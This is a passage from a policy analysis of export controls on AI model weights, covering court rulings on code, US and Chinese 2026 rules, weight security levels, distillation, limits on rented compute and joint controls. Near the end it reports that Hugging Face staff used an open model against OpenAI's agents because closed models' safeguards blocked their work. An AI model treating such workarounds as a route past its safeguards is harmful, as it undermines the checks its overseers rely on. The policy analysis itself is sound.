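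In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also performs functions, which the government may regulate if the regulation passes a less demanding test than the one for censorship.

These cases did not settle the matter, though advocates of open models sometimes cite them as if they had. The full court withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling to rehear the case but never reheard it. The *Junger* court sent its case back without deciding whether the licensing scheme was lawful. In January 2000 the government had replaced licensing of published encryption source code with a rule that publishers notify officials by sending them the web address or a copy of the code. In 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods.

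### The gun files

In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department ordered the company to take them down, but people had reportedly already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The company sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court cited national security in refusing to suspend the restriction while the case continued. It did not decide the company's free speech claim. The government settled in 2018, and several states then sued to keep the files offline.

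The gun rule that came out of this dispute is a closer model for weights than the encryption rule. Gun files stay under the EAR after publication only if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine that uses them to make a firearm or its frame or receiver, so an article explaining how the pistol works is not controlled. A similar rule for weights could cover the file a computer loads to run the model but not the developer's technical paper. Courts have not settled whether the gun rule is constitutional.

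### Are weights speech?

The case for protecting weights as speech starts from the encryption rulings. Researchers study weights to learn how models work and need them to check one another's results. Bambauer (2014) argues in *Is Data Speech?* that the First Amendment should apply when a government restricts data in order to limit what people can know. Models also help their users write. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the Constitution generally protects what such programs produce, partly because people have a right to receive it. On that view, a ban on publishing weights is somewhat like a ban on printing presses, because both restrict a tool for producing speech.

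Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in an essay for the legal site Lawfare, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people write and read source code, whereas an algorithm sets a model's weights and a computer uses them. Weights therefore look more like object code, and the *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether object code is protected. Kerr (2000), in *Are We Overprotecting Code?*, criticized the *Junger* court's test as too broad because an expert can learn something from almost any object.

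Rozenshtein has the better argument about most downloads, because most people who download a model want to run it. But whether weights count as speech may matter less than both sides suggest. Even if they do, under *Junger* the government can regulate what they do, provided it shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". Foreign availability is therefore a constitutional argument against a ban as well as a practical one. A company forbidden to publish a model could argue that the ban achieves little if anyone can download a Chinese model with equal hacking ability. The government's legal case would be strongest for a model clearly ahead of every open one, which is also the model for which a ban would make most sense.

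### US policy since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied the question for the Biden administration. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

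Some members of Congress wanted to clarify the government's powers first. In May 2024, members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act in the House. It would have amended the 2018 export control law to give BIS explicit authority over AI systems. A House committee approved the bill, but it did not become law. Opponents feared that a later administration would use it against open models.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "supportive environment" for open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

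The main measures of 2026 did not change this. The June letter, the November chip rule and the proposed Remote Access Security Act do not cover publication, and the White House review set up on 2 June is voluntary. An American company could publish a model as capable as Kimi K3 without a license from BIS. Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack, and no open model could do anything similar in 2024. By NTIA's reasoning, that is a good reason to look at the evidence again.

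### China's draft of October 2026

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and dual-use items. For AI models, however, the government chose to use a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Akin notes that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and is separate from the dual-use system. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the United States threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

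On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out the tests for large models. A license requirement would apply to the weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code and architecture of any model that meets one of these conditions:

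- it took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top 10 on performance, usage, safety or certain other measures

The first test would cover no models yet. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the second test. Developers could avoid it by building slightly smaller models, but they seem to be moving toward larger ones, since Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The third test is vague because the draft names no ranking. It could cover a small model that leads in one specialty, which might well be hacking.

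China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public. For later open releases, the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licenses that let exports go ahead more or less as soon as the exporter files, according to its answers to reporters in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports the same distinction. Foreign customers could still use even the largest models through an app or API without a license, much as under the American rule of 2025.

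Unlike US law, the Chinese draft would treat publication itself as an export. An automatic license restricts almost nothing today, but it makes the developer file before publishing, and officials could later end automatic approval without designing a new system. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke likewise reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off open models, even though it is not doing so now.

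The cyber entries could matter sooner. The draft bans exporting AI technology for generating malicious code, and no license could permit such an export because licenses exist only for restricted technology. It is unclear whether the ban could cover a general model, but if officials decided that it did, the promise of automatic licenses would presumably not help the model's developer.

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, stresses that registration is not a license and that the easing measures do not apply until the final catalogue takes effect. An account run by the state broadcaster said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The state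 had an interest in publicizing this, but it suggests that registration did not block either company.

Reports of what will happen next rely on unnamed sources. *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, a Reuters story in The Standard, cites one source who expects adoption by the end of 2026 and another who says that in the worst case developers might need separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model. An earlier Reuters report, discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, cited three people on meetings between the ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of them said the talks covered limits on both closed and more open models, possibly only future ones.

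Companies have meanwhile become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft may not be the cause, since Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons, and the companies had other grounds for concern. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

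### Stopping the first copy

A government that acts after publication can punish the developer and order websites to remove the weights. This makes the model harder for casual users to find and may stop reputable companies from hosting it, but copies would stay online, as Transpacifica points out about China.

American courts usually prefer to let people publish and impose penalties afterwards if the publication was unlawful. With weights, penalties come too late to prevent the harm, so an effective rule has to require permission in advance, which is the kind of restriction courts distrust most. Even so, in 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, since there was no longer anything to protect. An order against one company's weights could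 likewise become pointless if another developer released similar ones.

Advance notice of a new rule can speed up the releases the rule is meant to stop. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft rule gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before it becomes final, because it would not cover models already released. An American proposal open for public comment would create the same incentive. BIS could avoid this by issuing an immediate order to one company, but that would give officials the kind of discretion the *Bernstein* panel objected to.

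### Notice periods and defenders first

A government can ask for less than a license. The table compares some options, most of which developers could also adopt by themselves.

| Measure | What happens before publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, as for encryption source code in 2000 | The developer tells officials where the file will be | No time to act if notice comes on the day of release |
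| Notice period | A government laboratory tests the weights for a fixed number of days | Officials may have no power to act on a bad result |
| Defenders first | The developer uses the model to find flaws and warns those affected | Helps only with flaws found and fixed in time |
| Hosted release first | Customers use the model for some months through a monitored service | Delays private use and research that needs the weights |
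| Reduced hacking ability | The developer trains the model to be worse at attacks | Attackers may restore the ability by retraining |

A notice period seems the most useful option to put into law, since it would leave time for adversarial fine-tuning. It is also easier to defend in court than a license, because the developer may publish when the period ends. If Congress wanted to let officials block a release, it could answer the *Bernstein* panel's objections by publishing the failing score, setting a short deadline after which the developer may publish, and making the government justify any ban before a judge.

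Z.ai came closest to the defenders-first approach. Ding and Anderson report that before it published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and alerted organizations to weaknesses in their systems. The organizations presumably fixed some of them, but no warning before release could cover the attacks that GLM-5.3 can build from later security fixes. Defenders would need a continuing arrangement for software makers to deliver fixes to users faster, since the model will remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy.

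## By what other routes does the capability cross borders?

A closed model's hacking ability can reach another country even if the developer neither sends the weights abroad nor publishes them. Someone can steal the weights, a rival can train its own model on the closed model's answers, and a state with enough chips can train a comparable model from scratch. A license requirement for weights does little to prevent any of these.

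### How well do developers guard their weights?

The research organization RAND (2024) devised a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system could probably stop.

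| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Each level adds to the measures of the one below. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its defenses. At SL3 it moves them to dedicated machines, and staff can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. At SL4 it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

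RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, and experts disagree about which systems would qualify, so a developer's claim to have reached SL3 means little unless an outsider has checked it. No developer or government appears to have published such a check for a frontier company. In July 2026 RAND wrote only that the measures at lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing."

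License requirements don't stop theft, but the AI diffusion rule also set security conditions for storing model weights. Several of these match RAND's measures for SL3, including dedicated machines, a narrow interface and a program against insider threats. The cap on connection speeds resembles a measure from SL4. A data center that met the conditions would probably have been well defended against criminals, but less so against the foreign intelligence services that most worried BIS.

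The conditions also barely addressed the risk from the host government. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence service is willing to act against companies there. Because License Exception AIA allowed storage almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, an American developer could have put a frontier model in a country whose security service could enter the building where it was stored.

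Few leaks of model weights have been publicly confirmed. RAND counts one certain case, a Meta model in March 2023, and one arguable case, a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither is known to have involved a break-in. Meta had given its weights to researchers who applied for them, and Mistral had supplied its model to early customers. A license requirement could reduce such leaks by limiting how many foreigners hold a copy, but an American recipient can leak the file just as easily.

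No later theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

### What does distillation copy?

A company that wants to distill a closed model sends it a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. For a question $x$ and a saved answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

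$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The training loss is small when the student model assigns a high probability to each token of the saved answer. The company never needs the original weights, and the student can have a different architecture.

Copying a model through its answers loses much of the original. A saved answer shows which tokens the closed model produced, but not how likely it was to produce others, and developers often hide the model's full reasoning. The student model may also learn little about subjects the company didn't ask about, and a small student can't hold all of a large model's knowledge.

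Hacking ability should be harder to copy from a model than most skills, because providers block many of the answers that would teach it. But they do answer ordinary programming questions, and a model that learns programming from those answers probably gets better at hacking too.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so the per-account usage limit in RAND's SL3 measures would hardly have slowed this campaign.

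Assuming the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, the developers collected about 32 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion, about 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale can improve an already trained model, but it can't replace the main training run. The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both called distillation "stealing." The administration was reportedly considering sanctions. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would discourage American companies from using Kimi, but would probably achieve little, according to Transformer, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation.

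There is little independent evidence that distillation transfers hacking skill. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, training on a stronger model's solutions added no more than four percentage points, though a company with millions of saved answers might gain more. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, which is consistent with distillation passing on common skills but not rare ones. The result is equally consistent with Moonshot having copied nothing and having fewer chips than its American rivals.

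The AI diffusion rule did not restrict the API access that makes distillation possible. Providers can make distillation harder by verifying customers and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

### Can a rival train its own model?

A state with enough advanced chips can train its own model without anyone else's weights, so controlling weights isn't enough without also controlling chips. Weight controls also make chip controls more effective, because a rival that obtains finished weights can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

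According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in the whole year for all its customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. He had some reason to stress the shortage, because he was explaining to investors what held his company back, but the remarks weren't meant for American officials.

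Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. Some can buy American chips under the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026. Under the Federal Register text, a product's total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, which could still be a large number. Kratsios has said that Moonshot trained Kimi on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

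Chinese companies commonly rented computing power well before that. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia.

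### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

The BIS rule that removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026 also restricted this kind of renting. An exporter needs a license once it knows that a foreign data center gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) across all the chips involved. According to National Law Review, 758 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed the limit. The AI diffusion rule had let each customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a license.

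A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a common choice for training, 12,000,000 TPP is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} = 750{,}000 \text{ trillion} = 7.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

Chips don't reach their top speed in practice, because they spend time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of it and never stop, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations takes

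$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 10.6 years. A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s, almost 40 times the limit. Smaller runs are much more practical.

| Training run | Operations | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 with 1 percent of its original compute | $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2 days |
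| Training Kimi K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 months |
| Largest Chinese runs known by October 2026 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 2 years |
| The AI diffusion rule's threshold | $10^{26}$ | 10.6 years |

Training with 8-bit operations would halve these times. Even then, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take too long to be useful under the limit, but adapting an existing open-weight model for hacking would fit well within it.

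A company can't easily get around the limit by splitting a training run between data centers, because the parts of the run have to exchange data constantly and BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers," including those with only a digital connection. But the 95 eight-chip servers that make up the limit could each run a separate copy of a compressed Llama 3.1 405B, and an attacker could rent more servers in other data centers without linking them. The limit is therefore much better at slowing the training of new models than at preventing attacks with existing ones.

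The rule depends heavily on what exporters know about their customers' customers. If a data center refuses to say who its customers are, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before shipping. BIS also wants to know when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company. Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

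National Law Review points out that the wording still doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because their chips were never exported. BIS guidance from May 2025, summarized by Mondaq, treats training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign wherever the data center is, but only because the model might have weapons or military-intelligence uses.

Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an employee can give away some methods in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. If leaked methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level, a model that would have taken 10.6 years to train at the limit would take about 3.5. Protecting such knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on staff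 travel. Some measures might take years to prepare and need government help.

### Which routes does a weight control close?

| Route | Effect of a license requirement for weights | Measure that addresses the route more directly |
|---|---|---|
| Open transfer to a foreign company | Closes it, unless officials grant a license | None needed |
| Theft | Helps only if licenses come with storage conditions, and only for copies abroad | Security requirements for every copy, including those in the United States |
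| Distillation | None | Customer checks and monitoring by the provider |
| Independent training | None | Limits on chips and rented computing power |
| Leaked training methods | None | Restricting each employee to the methods they need |

Stealing weights from a well-guarded developer and training a model independently are realistic mainly for states and large companies. A criminal gang lacks both the hackers to steal weights and the chips to train a model. It benefits when a company that has trained or distilled a capable model publishes the weights, and by then an export control on the original model can't stop the gang from getting them.

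## Could several states run a weight control together, and what would it buy?

Every control on model weights so far has been national, so a buyer turned down by one government could look for a comparable model in another country. Several governments acting together could close off some of those alternatives, but how many depends mainly on whether China takes part.

The United States and China have roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review. Stanford's AI Index, which the article cites, lists 59 notable models from American organizations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. No other country had more than eight. France's Mistral is the only developer outside those two countries that people regularly place near the frontier, but its current flagship performs like a strong open-weight model rather than a frontier one.

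| Form | Who must agree | How they decide | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar listing | All 42 members, including Russia | Consensus, then each member's own law | All Chinese developers |
| Matching national controls | Each ally that trains or stores frontier weights | Each government writes its own rule | Chinese developers, and those of any ally that declines |
| Understanding with China | At least the United States and China | Negotiation, then each side's own law | Mistral and smaller developers, unless their governments join |

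### A Wassenaar listing

A member would propose an entry for weights, perhaps modeled on ECCN 4E091, and every other member would have to accept it. Russia, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists as a member, has already blocked several additions in other fields. According to an analysis quoted in WorldECR (2024), Russia stays because membership lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests and ensure that the arrangement isn't used against it. The other members can't easily expel Russia, because it would not vote for its own removal.

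They could not easily bring China in either, since new members also need every existing member's consent. Montenegro's government says it meets the conditions, but the country has been unable to join, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Even if Russia agreed, listing weights would do little to control open models, because Wassenaar's general notes exempt technology and software in the public domain. Members would have to change that exemption as well to cover published weights. Any member could also approve a transfer that another had refused. Members also share their experience of licensing and enforcement, and a frank discussion of how American developers guard their weights would be useful to Russian intelligence.

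### Matching controls among allies

Since 2024 a group of Wassenaar members has avoided the veto by adopting the same controls separately. On 6 September 2024 BIS introduced a framework for this, which CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes. It covers items such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment, and its central part is a license exception. If an ally adopts its own rule for quantum computers, for example, and BIS considers it equivalent, American companies can ship them there without applying for a license. The countries don't vote on the controls, and a government that declines to adopt them doesn't get the exception.

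The European Union followed a year later. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the EU updated its control list on 8 September 2025 to add quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits that Russia had kept off the common lists. A one-year delay is short for export law, but it is longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed models.

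If Britain adopted a weight control with the same threshold, storage conditions and limits on onward transfer as an American one, an American developer could send weights to a data center in London without a license, and British officials would decide whether a copy could go on to Brazil. The AI diffusion rule offered allies much less, because BIS chose 18 partner destinations itself and kept the decision about onward transfers.

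Unlike the allied controls on lithography machines, an allied control on weights would leave out one of the two main producers, China, whose developers publish most of their best models. Allies could keep closed weights from moving between companies, but they could not stop Chinese developers from releasing new open models, such as future versions of Kimi or GLM.

### What have the United States and China discussed?

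An understanding with China would have little diplomacy to build on. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Four months later, before talks in New York, he went further in a statement to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*: "We expect our discussions to cover both open and closed weight models."

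It is unclear whether the United States and China discussed controls on model weights. At the talks on 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Later that week the governments announced a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. The passages from the two announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but do not mention weights.

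In October Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. He also thought Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. That suggests open models came up, but he did not say anyone had proposed limiting them.

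The dialogue continued around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The main result he announced afterwards was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No public account of any of these meetings describes an agreement, or even a proposal, to restrict the transfer or publication of weights.

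Trump's public position leaves little room for a joint control. In his speech at Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

### How would partners check on each other?

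States running a weight control together would have to supervise the places where weights are stored, because border checks would not work. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but weights leave a data center as encrypted data, which a network operator can't readily tell from a backup.

A developer could keep a register of every copy and a log of everyone who had access to it. Outside auditors would compare the register with the machines and test the defenses. Each government would fine or prosecute companies that transferred weights without permission, and would quickly tell its partners about any theft. These measures work best against companies with money and staff in a participating country. They work less well against foreign spies, who have neither at risk. Audits also can't find copies that the logs missed.

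Partner states can monitor chips more easily than weights. Few companies make advanced chips, and an inspector can count the ones in a data center and ask about any that are missing. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days also needs about 29,000 processors, which fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts.

BIS has tried to control weights through its chip export rules. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China made approval depend on several promises, including, according to National Law Review, one by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips. Partner states could easily copy that condition, but they would have more trouble checking whether a company had complied.

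Each partner would also have to trust the others' auditors. If Britain certified a data center carelessly, an American developer's weights would be at risk there, and American officials might learn of the mistake only after a theft. They could ask to inspect the data center themselves, but many governments would resist letting foreign officials into a site that also holds domestic companies' data.

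A promise not to publish weights is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a model is available for download. This matters for an understanding with China, since the two governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their best laboratories. The drawback is that the first violation does all the damage, because weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

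The new US–China channel could in principle carry warnings about stolen weights. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He was talking about AI agents that break into foreign systems. A government would probably be slower to report the theft of a developer's weights, especially if it suspected the other government.

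### Who would want to join?

China has reasons to keep its models open. Customers and researchers abroad build on them, which gives Chinese companies influence they could not get by selling a slightly weaker closed model. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes open weights as a geopolitical position for China and says that roughly 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face have a Chinese base.

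But Beijing has not made an unconditional commitment to openness. In a July speech, Xi called for encouraging open source and, in his next point, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a familiar Chinese insistence on having both development and security even when they conflict. The commerce ministry's October draft, which would treat publishing the largest models as an export, fits that reading. The podcast suggests that a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases. It adds that, judging by China's handling of COVID-19, the government would end them without telling others what had happened.

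Countries with no frontier developer may object to any restriction. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A pact in which the two leading countries kept their weights from everyone else would closely resemble what Pakistan was complaining about.

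American allies worry about depending on Washington. President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in June that it would hurt everyone if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch." A matching control would give France a say over weights stored in France, but it would not stop Commerce from cutting off access to a model hosted in Virginia. An ally could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to hosted models as a condition of joining, though after the June letter that guarantee would have to be binding to be worth much.

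The leading state has a less public reason for caution. Its government may want the best hacking models for its own intelligence services. It would then hesitate to show allies the models' test scores, or to agree on a threshold that revealed what it considered dangerous. This motive is hard to document because no government has reason to advertise it. Bessent has said openly that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he calls the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In May he also said he did not think China would be discussing guardrails if it were ahead.

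### How much delay would it buy?

Suppose the best closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability today. An excluded actor gets that ability when someone publishes a comparable model or when the closed weights leak to that actor, whichever happens first. If publication comes after $L$ months and a leak after $T$ months, the delay is

$$D = \min(L,\ T)$$

A Wassenaar listing or an allied control could achieve a delay of at most $L$, which is the delay if closed weights never leaked. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, $L$ is about the open-weight lag, which AISI measured at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If allies also stopped publishing their own models, they would gain almost no further delay, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

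If the United States and China both held back open releases, $L$ would become the lag of the best developer outside the agreement. There seems to be no published measurement of how far Mistral or any similar developer trails on hacking, so this lag has to be roughly calculated. If the outside developer has a tenth of a leading developer's training compute and learns new methods as fast as everyone else, it needs 15 to 25 months to catch up, because the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year on the estimates given earlier. If its compute also triples each year, it needs only 10 to 13 months. Fifteen months is a fair working figure, though much more uncertain than AISI's.

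Leaks shorten both delays. If the chance of a leak is a constant $h$ per month, the average delay is

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1 - e^{-hL}}{h}$$

Nobody knows the real value of $h$. The table uses assumed values of 5 percent a month for weights stored under present practices and 2 percent a month for weights under a joint control that includes security audits.

| | Leak risk 5% a month | Leak risk 2% a month |
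|---|---|---|
| Open releases continue, $L = 6$ | 5.2 months | 5.7 months |
| The US and China hold back, $L = 15$ | 10.6 months | 13.0 months |

On these assumptions, a joint control on closed weights alone adds about two weeks of delay. It cuts the leak risk by more than half, but an open-weight model is usually released before a leak would have happened. Holding back open releases alone adds more than five months. Once both countries do that, the same security measures for closed weights add 2.4 months instead of half a month, because those weights remain worth stealing for longer.

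An intelligence service that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so a ransomware gang would usually have to wait the full six or fifteen months. For gangs, a control on closed weights therefore adds even less than the table suggests, while an agreement on open releases adds more.

Distillation shortens the lag $L$ itself. If copying answers from American models saves Chinese developers three months, which is only an assumption, successfully blocking it would lengthen a six-month lag to nine. Providers would have to do the blocking, but allied governments could encourage them to share information about suspicious accounts much sooner than the governments could agree on a control list.

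Developers outside a US–China agreement depend even more on other developers' models. National Law Review reports that the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Without new Chinese releases to build on, such projects could fall more than 15 months behind. But they could distill the closed models that Chinese and American companies still offered as a service, which would shorten that lag.

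All these delays apply only to abilities beyond those of models already published, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### Is the delay worth having?

Suppose that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every six months. If a comparable open model appears after six months, half of the systems are still exposed. If it appears after fifteen months, about 18 percent are. Large organizations will mostly repair their systems faster than this average, and small ones more slowly. When Mythos Preview appeared, for example, the US Treasury worked first with the 11 largest banks and planned to reach regional and community banks later. A six-month delay might protect the largest banks well but hardly help the smaller ones.

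The best argument for a joint control is that it can impose little burden if it leaves hosted models alone. The allies would share a security standard for a small number of very valuable files, and none of them could attract data centers by offering laxer rules. The two-week figure is only an average. Most models would never leak, but one leak of a model far ahead of every open one could do great harm, so a fairly light precaution against it may be worthwhile.

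An agreement with China on open releases could do much more. The two governments could ask developers to wait a year before publishing any model that scores above an agreed level on hacking tests, while defenders used it as a hosted service. Both countries have an interest in this, because a criminal with a strong open model can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. The United States would give up the AI diffusion rule's aim of keeping such models from Chinese state hackers, but those hackers will have Chinese models with or without an agreement.

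However, open models help some defenders that closed models don't. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff had used a Chinese open model against OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked their work. Under a year's wait, a company in that position would have to use an older model or depend on a provider to admit it to a special program. Smaller companies and researchers in poorer countries would be the least likely to get in.

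The control would also cost developers business, which would weaken it. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work, some of those users would switch to a developer outside the agreement that still published its own. The extra revenue would help that developer buy chips and catch up, so a fifteen-month delay would shrink over time. The allies' version has a milder form of the same problem, because companies that can't host American weights have a reason to install Chinese ones.

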